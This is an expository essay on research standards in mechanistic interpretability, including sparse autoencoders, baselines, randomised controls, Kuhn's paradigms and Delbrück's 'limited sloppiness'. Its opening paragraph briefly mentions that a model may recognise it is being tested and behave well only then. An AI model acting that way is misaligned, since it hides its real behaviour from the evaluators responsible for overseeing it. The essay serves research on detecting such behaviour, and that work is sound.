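# Whether a Young Interpretability Field Can Afford Early Sloppiness

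## Interpretability research and the dispute over early errors

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network's internal parts produce its behaviour. Engineers build a large language model by designing a training procedure that adjusts billions of numbers, the model's weights, until the model predicts text well. They do not write the resulting computation, and usually they cannot say how the model arrives at an answer. Interpretability researchers try to work that out from the finished model, many of them for the sake of safety. A model may recognise that it is being tested and behave well only then. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that evaluators who see only a model's outputs will often miss this.

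The field took its present shape around 2020, and its researchers still disagree about what its basic objects are and how much error to tolerate while they work that out. Some argue that fast, error-tolerant exploration will find the right concepts sooner, as they say it did in early biology. Others argue that uncaught errors compound because later work takes them for granted, and that such errors also draw researchers to fashionable methods and waste effort that a quick check would have saved.

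### A unit for volcanoes

Suppose a researcher suspects that a language model has an internal unit for volcanoes. The model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. It passes every token through a stack of layers, and each layer represents the token as a long list of numbers called activations. In the simplest case, a unit is a neuron, which is one number in this list.

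A researcher runs a hundred thousand passages through a model, records one unit's value at every token, and reads the twenty passages where the value was highest. All twenty concern volcanoes: an eruption of Etna, ash over an airport, a school essay on Pompeii. She hypothesizes that the unit responds to volcanoes. To test this, she sets the unit to zero and runs the model again. The model predicts passages about volcanoes worse than before, but passages about tax law just as well.

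*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review by 29 researchers, breaks this kind of work into three steps: decompose the network into parts, describe what each part does, and validate the description. Our researcher took a neuron as her part, described it from the top passages, and validated the description by zeroing the neuron. If validation had failed, she would have changed either her description or how she had divided the network.

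If she is right, she will say that the model has a volcano **feature**. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in the space of activations whose activation predicts a concept and causally matters to how the model expresses it. Most researchers look for directions in that space. If $h(x)$ is the list of activations for an input $x$, they suppose that

$$h(x) \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i$$

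where each $\phi_i$ is a fixed direction, one of them for volcanoes, and $\alpha_i$ is how strongly that feature is present in this input. This is the linear representation hypothesis. A weak version, on which some concepts work this way, has a good deal of support; Sharkey and colleagues report that the strong version, on which all of them do, is false for some models. They also concede that nobody has a satisfying formal definition of a feature.

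Early work looked for neurons that each represented a single concept. Barez and colleagues give the example of an ideal neuron for the colour blue, whose value is large whenever the token is "blue" and close to zero otherwise. Changing that value pushes the output towards or away from blue things. Many neurons, though, turned out to be polysemantic, meaning that they respond strongly to several unrelated concepts, which is why researchers turned to directions. The volcano neuron might also respond to divorce proceedings, and the researcher would miss this if the divorce passages ranked just below the top twenty she read. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network can represent more features than it has dimensions, provided that only a few are active at a time.

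A **sparse autoencoder** (SAE) is a small second network used to separate such overlapping features. It turns the model's activations into a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero, then rebuilds the original activations from the few nonzero entries. Researchers call each entry in the list a latent. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) mostly used SAEs with a list 64 times as long as the activations and only 32 latents active at once. Researchers hope that each latent stands for one concept, so that one represents volcanoes and another represents divorce.

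She could also start from the concept and use a **probe**. She collects passages about volcanoes and passages about other things, then trains a simple classifier, often a logistic regression, to tell them apart using only the model's activations. If the probe does well, the activations contain information about volcanoes, though the model may not use it.

To find out whether the model uses the unit, she has to intervene. She can set the unit's value to zero, which is called **ablation**, or replace it with the value it took on another input, which is called **patching**. For example, she can copy the value from the Etna passage into a run on a passage about a bakery and check whether the model starts to predict words like "lava". A null result is hard to interpret with either method, because later layers sometimes compensate for a part she has removed.

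Even a genuine volcano feature explains little on its own. A **circuit** is a connected subgraph of the network that carries out one identifiable computation, with components or features as its nodes and the flow of information between them as its edges. In this example, an attention head (a component that moves information from one token to another) might carry information about "Etna" to the end of the sentence, where the volcano unit becomes active and a later layer raises the probability of "erupted". The researcher would support her claim by showing that these parts are enough to reproduce the prediction.

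### How the finding could be false

A **false positive** is a finding that researchers wrongly accept as real. The volcano unit could be one. It may respond only to the word "volcano" and not to the subject. Zeroing any unit with equally large values might hurt the model's performance on those passages just as much. And if she picked it from ten thousand units because its top passages were the tidiest, their tidiness is weaker evidence than it seems.

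One guard against this is a **baseline**, a simpler method that the new method should beat on the same task. If the researcher can pick out volcano passages equally well by counting words such as "lava" and "crater", she has gained little by finding the unit, at least for that purpose. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) built baselines for SAEs by fixing either the latents' directions or their patterns of activation at random values. These partly random SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 at detecting given concepts from a few latents, and 0.73 against 0.72 at editing the model's behaviour. These results mainly reveal a problem with the scores, since researchers can't validate either kind of SAE with a measure that doesn't distinguish between them. But Korznikov and colleagues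 also tested SAEs on synthetic data whose true features they knew in advance, and three of four leading designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of those features.

A **randomised-network control** is more drastic. The researcher repeats her whole analysis on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing, and sees whether she still finds a volcano unit. Heap and colleagues did this for SAEs on the Pythia models, open language models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. They had another language model describe each latent from the texts that activated it most, then scored how well the description identified the tokens that activated the latent in other text. In many settings, trained and random networks scored similarly.

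Heap and colleagues found a clear gap between the scores for random and trained networks in the smallest models, which narrowed as the models grew. They note that Bricken and colleagues ran the same control on a one-layer network in 2023 and saw the scores separate well. The latents also differed. In random networks they tended to respond to one token or a handful, while in the trained network they became less tied to particular tokens in the deeper layers. So our researcher should expect to find a unit for the word "volcano" in a random network, but she should be much more surprised to find one that also responds to an essay on Pompeii that never uses the word.

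Peer review does not reliably settle conflicts between interpretability findings. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) opens with two peer-reviewed studies, by Chughtai and colleagues in 2023 and Stander and colleagues in 2024, that proposed competing explanations for the same mechanism in a neural network. The paper argues that expert groups verify their own work rigorously, but the broader community has no widely enforced standard for doing so.

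### What the two sides disagree about

If the researcher has found her volcano unit by Tuesday, she can spend the rest of the week on controls, using the random network, the word list, and fifty other units ablated for comparison. Or she can look at two hundred more units and perhaps notice that hardly any of them keeps to one topic. That would be more useful than anything she could learn about the volcano unit, because it would show that she had been looking for the wrong kind of thing. Something similar happened when the field gave up on single neurons.

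If a researcher skips the controls and the unit she reports is an artefact, the error may spread to other people's work. A colleague might cite the unit, a student might base a circuit on it, and a year later someone would have to find out why the results don't hold together. The dispute is over whether tolerating such errors early on leads to the right concepts sooner or creates more work than it saves.

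Chris Olah, who led the early research on circuits and co-founded the AI company Anthropic, defends qualitative work in *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, written with his colleague Adam Jermyn. They want researchers to treat images, examples and other unsummarised observations as results in their own right, because a field without settled concepts must first find out which hypotheses are worth testing. They distrust numbers that nobody has tied to the property of interest, and they give an example from their own work. A change to their dictionary learning (the family of methods that includes SAEs) looked promising on summary statistics, and only when they inspected the features did they see that the statistics had misled them. On this view, our researcher would do better to read several hundred passages than to report a single interpretability score. Olah and Jermyn do not reject quantitative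 research, and they warn that it is "exceedingly easy to fool oneself" with qualitative research.

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, urges researchers to work fast but stay sceptical. In *My Research Process Key Mindsets Truth Seeking*, Nanda (2025) separates exploring a problem from the later stage of testing a specific hypothesis. During exploration, he writes, it is "not too bad if you end up believing false things for a bit", so long as researchers move fast and keep trying to falsify their beliefs. Studying a single prompt in depth is fine at this stage. At the testing stage, he wants them to use quantitative evidence and, if they must use case studies, to choose them at random, because it is easy to cherry-pick by accident.

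Nanda estimates that at least half of papers are basically useless because the researchers weren't sceptical enough, and he warns that researchers who are sloppy in the name of speed introduce bugs that slow them down later. In his guide for newcomers, *How to Become a Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher* (2025), he tells them to assume by default that their research is false. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he describes how his team has since turned from ambitious reverse engineering towards proxy tasks, measurable stand-ins for real safety problems that researchers can use to test whether an insight holds up.

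Maxime Méloux and three co-authors start from statistics. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, take their title from a neuroscience study whose authors put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and, with the standard analyses of the time, found regions that seemed to respond to human social situations. They want researchers to treat an explanation as an estimate from data, like any other statistical inference. The researcher first declares three things. She chooses a distribution $\mu$ over the questions her explanation must answer, such as "how does the prediction change if I zero this unit on this passage?". She chooses the class of explanations she will consider, say all claims of the form "this unit carries that topic". And she chooses a measure $D$ of how wrong an answer is. The error of an explanation $e$ is then its average error over the questions:

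$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\left[ D\big(q(\mathfrak{C}),\, S_e(q)\big) \right]$$

Here $q(\mathfrak{C})$ is the answer the researcher gets from the real network and $S_e(q)$ is the answer she would predict from the explanation. The best explanation is the one with the lowest error, but sometimes there is a tie. If "this unit carries volcanoes" and "this unit carries natural disasters" have the same error, she has no grounds for choosing between them. Méloux and colleagues would have her report both, or else ask questions for which the two explanations lead to different predictions. They also want her to state her uncertainty and compare the finding with explicit alternatives, including a network with random weights.

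Méloux and colleagues seem to oppose Nanda's tolerance for a week of false beliefs, but they expressly exempt exploratory work, whose purpose is to generate hypotheses. The dispute is over which errors to tolerate and for how long, and nobody in it defends carelessness itself. Olah and Jermyn accept work without error bars but object strongly to precise measurements of the wrong quantity. Nanda tolerates a false belief only while the researcher holding it is trying to disprove it, and only until well before publication.

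Heap and colleagues' finding that a standard score barely separates trained networks from random ones supports both sides of the dispute. It gives Olah and Jermyn a good example of a number that researchers trusted too soon, and Méloux and colleagues a good example of a control that researchers should have run routinely.

Exempting exploratory work from strict standards is difficult in practice because exploration has no clear end. A researcher may post online, as a curiosity, a unit that seems to respond to volcanoes, with the twenty passages that activate it most and a sentence of caution. She regards it as a hypothesis, but the next person who cites it may treat it as an established finding.

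## Whether the field is preparadigmatic

Researchers who want an exemption for exploratory work often appeal to the field's youth and call interpretability preparadigmatic, meaning that it does not yet have the shared concepts, methods and standards that scientists in older fields use to check one another's work. The idea comes from Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), which calls such a shared framework a paradigm and describes how sciences acquire one. If interpretability has no paradigm yet, some early error may be unavoidable. Not everyone in the field thinks it is preparadigmatic, and the argument for tolerating error may not need the label.

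### Electricity before Franklin

Kuhn describes the early stage in the chapter *The Route to Normal Science*, and his fullest example is research on electricity in the first half of the eighteenth century. The experimenters included Hauksbee, Gray and Du Fay, and most of them read each other's work, yet Kuhn counts almost as many views of electricity as important experimenters. Some took attraction as basic, explained repulsion as a kind of mechanical rebound, and put off studying conduction, which Gray had only just discovered. Others treated attraction and repulsion as equally basic but could explain only the simplest cases of conduction. A third group started from conduction and thought of electricity as a fluid running through bodies, but had trouble explaining attraction and repulsion.

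Without an agreed theory, nobody could tell which facts mattered, so people gathered them almost at random. Early writers reported that a rubbed glass rod attracts chaff, but almost none mentioned that the chaff then bounces off. They thought the bounce was a mechanical effect, and electricians only later recognised it as electrical repulsion. Casual collectors also rarely had the time or the tools to be critical. Francis Bacon's notes on heat, compiled a century earlier, mix useful observations with remarks on the warmth of dung heaps and a claim that slightly warm water freezes more easily than cold.

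The fluid theorists eventually ended the deadlock. Their theory could barely account for the known cases of attraction and repulsion, but it gave them the idea of bottling the fluid, and in the early 1740s at least two investigators independently built the Leyden jar, a device that stores charge. Benjamin Franklin won over other electricians mainly by explaining the jar, although he never quite explained why two negatively charged bodies repel each other. Kuhn quotes Bacon's remark that "truth emerges more readily from error than from confusion." The fluid theorists were wrong about a good deal, but their theory was definite enough for them to work out what to build next.

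Useful measurements of electrical force came even later. People had already weighed electrical forces with ordinary pan balances and found no simple regularity. Coulomb found his law with a special apparatus for measuring the force between point charges, and he looked for that force because he already believed that particles of electric fluid act on each other at a distance. Kuhn held more generally that scientists need a well-developed theory before they can make meaningful measurements, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas S. Kuhn (1922—1996)*. Interpretability researchers who distrust their own metrics make much the same argument.

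### The case for the label

Olah and Jermyn place interpretability at this stage. They write that the field has no established paradigm, and that even the idea of thinking of a model in terms of features is up for debate. Their reason is that they see interpretability researchers as being in the position of a physicist in the 1800s trying to explain how the Sun produces energy. A physicist testing general relativity against a rival theory of gravity can look for one number on which the two theories differ. The physicist in the 1800s could not have done this, because nuclear physics would not have been on his list of candidates.

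The field also has something like Kuhn's rival schools. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, distinguish four uses of the word "mechanistic". The strictest requires a causal claim, and the loosest covers all of interpretability. They trace the confusion to a split between the older community that interpreted language models within natural language processing and a newer one that formed separately under the mechanistic label. Researchers in explainable AI more broadly are no closer to agreement. *Position* (2026) reports a survey in which 34 responses covered 40 distinct methods. This variety is weak evidence of disagreement by itself, since people with different problems may need different tools, but *Position* also finds no consensus on what an explanation is.

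In 2024, Daniel Tan reviewed the leading candidates for a paradigm and concluded that the field lacks good ones. He was most impressed by Anthropic's 2021 mathematical framework, which decomposes a transformer (the standard architecture for language models) into many nearly linear pathways. He thinks it is an excellent paradigm but at too low a level, much as you could not learn whether an animal has goals from a complete chemical description of it. He gave the linear representation hypothesis two out of five both for generality and for how well other researchers can build on it. If a researcher looks for a linear representation of a concept and doesn't find one, she can't tell whether the model stores the concept in another form or her dataset was bad.

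Tan also cites a thought experiment by Lucius Bushnaq about how missing concepts can mislead researchers. Suppose a unit in a network tracks the entropy of a physical system, and the researcher studying it has never heard of entropy. She notices that the unit is more active when the system is warmer, and sometimes also when two gases mix, so she concludes that it is polysemantic. Repeating every measurement and running every control wouldn't correct her mistake, because she lacks the concept of entropy.

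### Sharkey's two waves

Lee Sharkey, first author of the *Open Problems* review, argues in a June 2025 post, *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, that the field has had a paradigm all along. It inherited almost all its concepts and methods from computational neuroscience and from connectionism, the tradition of modelling the mind with networks of simple units. Researchers in those fields already held that networks represent things, that many neurons can share a representation, and that representations can lie on top of one another. An interpretability researcher who reads the passages that most activate a unit is doing roughly what Hubel and Wiesel did in 1959 to show what particular neurons in the brain specialise in. Sharkey does not think the inheritance was lucky, because computational neuroscience has itself made limited progress.

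He sees smaller paradigms, which he calls waves, within the inherited one. The first wave ran from about 2012 to 2021. Some machine learning researchers doubted at the time that neural networks contained any interesting structure, so finding any was a contribution, as Zeiler and Fergus did in 2013 by visualising the intermediate layers of an image classifier. By 2020 Olah and others were calling features the fundamental units of networks. Polysemantic neurons caused trouble for the first wave. Researchers had noticed them in deep networks by 2016, and neuroscientists had known of them, under the name "mixed selectivity", since perhaps 1998.

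*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) began the second wave with an in-depth study of superposition. Several groups then took up sparse dictionary learning, another method with a history in neuroscience, and began to study latents instead of neurons. They soon found that sparse autoencoders tend to underestimate how strongly features are active, an error known as shrinkage, and a flurry of proposed fixes followed. Kuhn calls this normal science, in which researchers solve puzzles within a framework they take for granted.

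Sharkey lists other anomalies that nobody has fully resolved:

- The definition of a feature is still missing, and Sharkey has come to believe that many of the field's conceptual problems follow from this.
- Some features seem to need several dimensions. A model may arrange the days of the week in a circle, for example, and researchers have no general way to say where such a feature begins and ends.
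- Features lie in particular geometric arrangements relative to one another, and second-wave researchers cannot explain why.
- An SAE with too few latents misses features, but the latents of a larger SAE turn out not to be basic units either.
- Latents split and absorb one another. In a larger SAE, a volcano latent may split into one for lava and one for ash. Or it may stay silent on passages about Etna because a more specific Etna latent has taken them over. Sharkey infers that sparsity is not really what researchers should be optimising.
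- It is unclear what it means for a representation to span several layers or attention heads, and the partial solutions on offer do not fit together.
- Researchers who use latents for practical tasks report mixed results.

Sharkey dates the crisis to 2025, when a discouraging paper on that last point by Smith and colleagues was, in his view, the final straw. He tentatively suggests that parameter decomposition, which his team works on, may offer a way out. This method splits a network's weights, rather than its activations, into components that add up to the original network, and looks for the simplest set in which each input needs only a few components. A feature is then a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism. Sharkey is careful not to call this a third wave. Goodfire, the interpretability company where he works, has since applied a version of the method to a language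 model.

### What the label changes

Sharkey concedes that his answer depends on where one places the field. As a branch of computational neuroscience, it has a paradigm. But he thinks one could validly call it preparadigmatic as a branch of machine learning, where its researchers have had to fight for recognition and for an agreed set of facts. This fits the view Kuhn later took in a 1969 postscript, that a paradigm governs a group of practitioners before it governs a subject matter, so a historian must first identify the group.

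In the same postscript Kuhn withdrew part of his original account. He now thought that even the rival schools of the early period have paradigms, and that the kind of paradigm changes when a science matures. A mature field's paradigm gives researchers challenging puzzles, clues to the solutions and assurance that a clever enough person will succeed. On this account, Sharkey's view and Olah and Jermyn's view can both be right, because interpretability researchers share a way of working but have no assurance that it will get them to the answers.

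The visible signs of a crisis don't settle whether the field is preparadigmatic. Kuhn's symptoms include open discontent, a willingness to try anything, and a turn to philosophy. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) looks like an example of the last, since it calls for philosophers as lasting partners in clarifying the field's concepts. But Kuhn's early schools relied on metaphysics too, and he says that research in a crisis closely resembles research before a paradigm. The difference, he thinks, is that disagreement in a crisis is smaller and better defined. Sharkey's list is fairly well defined. The doubt that Olah and Jermyn raise about features is much wider, though it is also the first item on his list.

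In a comment on Sharkey's post, Adam Shai asked whether a typical researcher should spend her time differently if the field has a poor paradigm than if it has none. Sharkey replied that he was not sure the question was "very action-relevant". He said he might once have told interpretability researchers to learn more neuroscience, but he doubted that this would have saved them a huge amount of time. Another commenter thought the field needed a word for areas without a good and relevant paradigm, because such areas call for a different approach to research. Tan preferred to say simply that interpretability lacks good paradigms.

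Shai also said that people have been sloppy with words such as "feature", "representation" and "circuit", and called this "totally excusable and arguably even a good idea" at the current level of understanding. People who say that features are the fundamental units of a network may mean representations or SAE latents. Shai thinks they usually also mean, without saying so, that a representation counts only if it plays a part in the mechanism, which is why papers in the field include interventions. So he is excusing loose vocabulary in researchers who still run causal tests.

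### What the case for tolerance needs

The argument for tolerating early errors relies partly on two premises. The first is that the field's concepts are unsettled, so a researcher may carefully check a claim that the field will soon abandon. The second is that she cannot trust her measures, so a careful check may add precision without making the claim more likely to be true. Neither premise depends on whether the field is preparadigmatic. If Sharkey is right, interpretability has a paradigm and still cannot define its central object. An electrician of the 1730s had no paradigm but could still check a result by rubbing the rod again to see whether it attracted the chaff. The premises hold for some questions and fail for others within the same field at the same time.

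A researcher can test whether a probe for volcano passages beats a baseline that counts words like "lava" without knowing what a feature is. She labels a thousand passages, trains both classifiers on some of them and compares how many of the rest each gets right. She has to choose her labels and baseline sensibly, but these are ordinary problems in machine learning. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) rates four families of interpretability methods and marks only probing as reproducible, though it gives probing no better than a "maybe" for falsifiability and for predicting behaviour. The field's youth doesn't excuse publishing the probe without comparing it to the baseline.

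Now suppose she wants to know whether "volcano" is a feature at all. A small SAE has one volcano latent, and a larger one has separate latents for lava, ash and Pompeii. Testing them on unseen passages won't show which SAE has found the model's real features. She could test both on synthetic data whose features she chose herself, but she would already have decided what a feature is. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) criticizes researchers for calling features "semantically meaningful" without any formal criterion. It suggests some criteria, such as whether a feature responds to interventions or stays the same across domains, but the field has not agreed on one. There is a good case for tolerance here, because the researcher may learn more by trying out loose definitions on many examples than by putting error bars on a count of features.

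The boundary between the two kinds of question also shifts. *Causality is Key* points out that researchers can ask whether different methods, such as probes and several types of SAE, converge on equivalent representations, and that this is probably easier to answer than whether any of them has found the true ones. Answering the easier question turns part of an open problem into something researchers can check, though it doesn't define a feature.

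### If Sharkey is right

Early electricians who left the bouncing chaff out of their notes could hardly have known it mattered, but interpretability researchers in Sharkey's second wave have much less excuse, because they have a list of the ways their methods fail. Before reporting a latent as representing volcanoes, a researcher can check whether it fails to activate on passages about Etna, and train a larger SAE to see whether it splits. She can also compare her method with a simpler one on any practical task she claims it helps with. The first wave suggests that such knowledge can go unused for years, since neuroscientists had described mixed selectivity well before interpretability researchers encountered polysemantic neurons.

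Kuhn's account of how scientists behave in a crisis supports the same conclusion. He writes that a scientist facing a serious anomaly first tries to isolate it more precisely, and pushes the existing rules harder than ever to see where they break. At the same time, she invents speculative theories that she can easily give up if they fail. She needs freedom to speculate, but she also needs reliable results, because a sloppy one could make the old rules seem to fail where they hold.

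A researcher does not have to resolve every anomaly before she goes on. Kuhn warns that a scientist who stops to examine each one will seldom get significant work done. For sixty years after Newton's computation, astronomers could predict only half of the observed motion of the moon's perigee, the point where its orbit comes closest to the Earth. They knew about the discrepancy and did not report that the prediction fitted. Some proposed changing the law of gravity, but most were patient, and in 1750 Clairaut showed that the error was in the mathematics used to apply the law. By the same standard, a researcher can work with SAEs without a theory of why latents absorb one another, so long as she checks whether her own latent does it and reports the answer.

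## Kinds of sloppiness and Delbrück's limited version

People who argue about sloppiness may mean at least five different failings. A researcher can define her terms loosely, let experimental conditions vary, leave out baselines and controls, fail to check her code, or claim more than her evidence supports. A careful reader can spot some of the resulting errors in minutes, but others stay hidden until somebody repeats the work.

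### Five ways to get a volcano wrong

Suppose the researcher writes that the model "has a volcano feature", and means only that one SAE latent is active on passages about volcanoes. A colleague takes her to mean that the model uses this latent to predict text. It is hard for her to notice the loose definition because she knows what she meant. Her colleague could catch it on first reading by asking what result would show that the sentence is false. If he uses "feature" as loosely as she does, the confusion may last until two groups try to combine their results and find they have counted different things.

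Uncontrolled conditions are harder for a reader to spot. Suppose her volcano passages come from an encyclopaedia and her comparison passages from court records. The unit may then be responding to encyclopaedia prose rather than to volcanoes. She can find out within a day by trying volcano passages from another source, and anyone who uses the unit on new text will probably find out too. But if everyone in the field uses one dataset with this flaw, they will all repeat her experiment and get the same wrong answer.

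A reviewer can see at once that a researcher has left out a baseline. Suppose she reports that her latent picks out volcano passages 94 per cent of the time, but she has not tried counting words such as "lava". The reviewer cannot know how well the word count would have done, though anyone with the passages could find out in an afternoon. The danger is that nobody will, because 94 per cent looks like a good result.

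Now suppose her ablation script contains a mistyped name and zeroes nothing. The model's predictions stay the same, and she concludes that the unit plays no part in them. She could catch the bug in minutes by trying to zero the whole layer with the same script, which should ruin the predictions. An outsider needs her code to find the bug. Without it, he has to write his own, and if his results differ from hers, he won't know whose script is wrong. Bugs also waste her own time, as Nanda warns.

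Overstated claims are the easiest kind of sloppiness to correct. If a researcher zeroes one unit on twenty passages and writes that the model "stores its knowledge of volcanoes" there, anyone who compares the sentence with the experiment can see that it claims too much. A colleague can point this out in a draft, and the researcher only has to rewrite the sentence. But readers who read only the abstract will miss the overstatement.

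### Careful work without numbers or hypotheses

Working without numbers is different from all of these failings. An anatomist who draws every cell on a slide, including the ones that spoil the pattern, and notes the stain and magnification gives other anatomists what they need to check the drawing. In *Serendipity*, a study of how unexpected discoveries come about, Yaqub (2016) thinks that fixed routines help people notice what they were not looking for. Pathologists, for example, examine a corpse in a fixed sequence and report on tumours in a set format so as not to miss anything important. The pathologist Robin Warren kept seeing bacteria in stomach biopsies when specialists believed that none lived there, and his work with Barry Marshall linked the bacteria to ulcers.

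The volcano researcher can do qualitative work on text just as carefully. She might read two hundred passages drawn at random from the whole range of the unit's values, not only the top, and write down every one that has nothing to do with volcanoes.

She does not need a hypothesis to be careful either. In *Entering New Fields*, the historian Friedrich Steinle describes a kind of experimentation that scientists typically practise when they have no theory, or not even a conceptual framework, to guide them. Elliott (2007) sums up its main features in *Varieties of Exploratory Experimentation in Nanotoxicology*. The experimenter systematically varies the conditions and looks for regularities of the form "if this, then that", and she often has to revise her concepts to state them. She may also strip the set-up down to the conditions the effect needs. Goethe experimented on colour in this way.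 According to Physics Today's *Exploratory experimentation*, he looked at painted images through a prism and systematically varied features such as their shape, size and colour.

Elliott's main case is research on whether very small manufactured particles are poisonous. In 2005 the toxicologist Günter Oberdörster and a group of experts laid out a plan for screening them. Nobody knew which properties made a particle harmful, so the group proposed recording many, including size, shape, surface charge, method of production and even how the material had been stored. They wanted the particles measured as supplied and, where possible, again when administered and after tissue had taken them up. Toxicologists usually expect harm to rise roughly in proportion to a substance's mass, but researchers found that a smaller mass of these particles could do as much harm or more if its total surface area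 was larger. They could hardly have seen this if they had recorded only mass.

An interpretability researcher who browses two hundred units with no idea what she will find can keep the same sort of record, noting for each unit the model version, the layer, the source of the passages and how many she read. The record takes a few lines of code, and it matters most when she finds something unexpected.

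### The effect that careful experimenters missed

Max Delbrück, a physicist turned biologist who shared a Nobel Prize in 1969, thought that a little sloppiness could help scientists make discoveries. His example was an effect of light on microbes. He told the story in a 1978 interview with Carolyn Harding, recorded in *Max Delbrück* (1979), an oral history for the Caltech archives.

Biologists in the 1940s often damaged bacteria, or phages (viruses that infect bacteria), with ultraviolet light and measured how many survived. To count the phages that were still active, an experimenter put the irradiated phages on a plate covered with a layer of bacteria. Each active phage multiplied and destroyed the bacteria around it, leaving a small hole called a plaque, so the experimenter could count the plaques.

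None of them knew that the count depended on the light in the room. Ordinary visible light can revive a microbe that ultraviolet has inactivated, an effect called photoreactivation. An experimenter who measures survival in daylight therefore counts far more survivors than one who works in the dark or in red light. We now know that ultraviolet damages DNA and that an enzyme powered by visible light repairs it. Friedberg (2015), in *A history of the DNA repair and mutagenesis field*, calls photoreactivation the first mechanism of DNA repair that scientists worked out.

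Delbrück was amazed that nobody had found so striking an effect earlier, since many people had done the experiment, including him and his collaborator Salvador Luria. Delbrück thought they had done it too carefully, always in the same light. Albert Kelner, who found the effect in bacteria, and Renato Dulbecco, who found it in phages, had been a little less strict. They put their plates in different places, and their water bath was sometimes near the window and sometimes not, and they noticed that the results were very different.

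Delbrück chaired a meeting at Oak Ridge about the discovery, and said in his introduction that it showed the usefulness of limited sloppiness. Someone who is too sloppy never gets reproducible results and can't conclude anything. Someone who is just a little sloppy will occasionally see something startling and ask what he did differently this time. If he accidentally changed only one thing, he can "nail it down". Delbrück called this the "Principle of Limited Sloppiness".

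His account has three conditions. Few things may vary, ideally only one, and the rest of the procedure must be steady enough to give a normal result. The experimenter must notice when a result departs from the normal one. He must then find the cause by deliberately changing the suspected factors one at a time.

Dulbecco's recollection shows how much care the last two conditions take. In *The phenomenon of photoreactivation*, a 2005 interview, he says his laboratory always made two identical plates for each test to guard against error. He stacked the pair on the bench while the agar set. The two plates gave the same count when the phages had received no ultraviolet, but when the phages had been irradiated, one plate always had more plaques. He first suspected temperature, but ruled it out by trying the plates at different temperatures. Then he noticed a large fluorescent lamp above the bench.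 He left some plates in the light and kept others out of it, and the difference was clear.

So the accident caused the variation, but Dulbecco noticed it because he routinely used more than one plate per test to check for error. With only one plate, he would have had nothing to compare the result with.

Luria was away at a meeting at the time. He had been studying a different kind of recovery, in which several damaged phages infect the same bacterium, and when he came back and saw the data he feared that light had caused this recovery too. They repeated the experiments with and without light and found that the two effects were separate. Dulbecco published a short report early on because the new effect could lead others working with irradiated phages to misinterpret their results.

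The accounts differ in ways that weaken Delbrück's version a little. He spoke of daylight and windows, while Dulbecco remembered a lamp. Dulbecco's *Experiments on photoreactivation of bacteriophages inactivated with ultraviolet radiation* (1950), written soon after the event, describes plates that lay for several hours under a fluorescent lamp and had more plaques than similar plates kept in the dark. The paper describes the observation as an accident, as Delbrück did, but places it shortly after Kelner's discovery became known. In the interview, Dulbecco recalls thinking of that discovery when he saw the lamp. He knew what light could do to irradiated bacteria, so Delbrück's two cases are not quite independent.

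### Why Kelner was angry

Everyone at Oak Ridge found the remark convincing except Kelner, who was furious. "I was not sloppy!" he told Delbrück, who had a hard time calming him down.

Kelner had a point. His plates varied wildly within a single experiment, which must have seemed a nuisance, since he was trying to produce mutations with ultraviolet light. Explaining the variation was not his main task, and the time he spent on it hastened the end of his position. He kept at it until he traced the variation to visible light from the windows and lamps, which he reported in *Effect of Visible Light on the Recovery of Streptomyces Griseus Conidia* (1949). He had left one condition uncontrolled without knowing it mattered. A sloppy worker would have averaged the plates, or thrown out the odd ones, and carried on.

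Delbrück himself had doubts about the principle of limited sloppiness. When Harding asked whether he encouraged it in his students, he said that most of them were too sloppy anyway, so he had to encourage the "limited" part. He did see a drawback in excessive care, recalling that Luria always did things exactly the same way and so missed a number of discoveries that others made. But he also said that the principle was not really useful, because it is difficult to say what "limited" means, and that it was more a topic of conversation than a real principle. The National Academies Press memoir *Max Ludwig Henning Delbrück* treats it as an example of his wit.

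In 1955 Luria also recommended a little mess in the laboratory, "provided one is aware of the element of untidiness" (quoted in Yaqub). He could then trace an unexpected result to an untidy but known feature of the experiment. This is stricter than Delbrück's version and goes some way towards defining "limited", because the experimenter must know where the untidiness is before an unexpected result appears. Kelner and Dulbecco did not know that light was the uncontrolled condition, so they would have failed Luria's test until they looked for the cause.

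We can't learn from stories like this one how often sloppiness leads to a discovery. Yaqub collected 118 examples of lucky discovery, starting from the archive of the sociologist Robert Merton, and errors and spills feature prominently in them. But people don't write down the untidy experiments that produced nothing, and Merton knew that many of the anecdotes were exaggerated or apocryphal. The principle requires only that a small uncontrolled variation can expose something that strict uniformity had hidden. The photoreactivation story, which is better documented than most, establishes that it can.

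### Accidents with prompts and seeds

The same thing can happen with a language model. The researcher measures her volcano unit on the same sentence in two notebooks and gets 9 in one and 2 in the other. She finds that one notebook adds a line break before the text. When she removes it, the values agree, so she learns that the unit depends partly on formatting. If she had been tidier and used one template throughout, she would have reported the value as a response to volcanoes alone.

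Random seeds are an even closer parallel to the light. An SAE begins training from random numbers determined by a seed. Good practice is to set the seed so that anyone who reruns the code gets the same SAE. But a researcher who always uses the same seed will find the same volcano latent every time, and may take this as evidence that the latent is really there. One day she forgets to set the seed and the latent is gone. She restores the old seed and the latent comes back. She then trains ten more SAEs with ten different seeds and finds the latent in only four, so it had looked reliable because she had kept the seed constant.

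These accidents meet Delbrück's conditions because only one thing varied and she could trace it. If she had also changed the layer, the dataset and the model version since the day before, and had kept no record, she would have a surprising result with too many possible causes to investigate.

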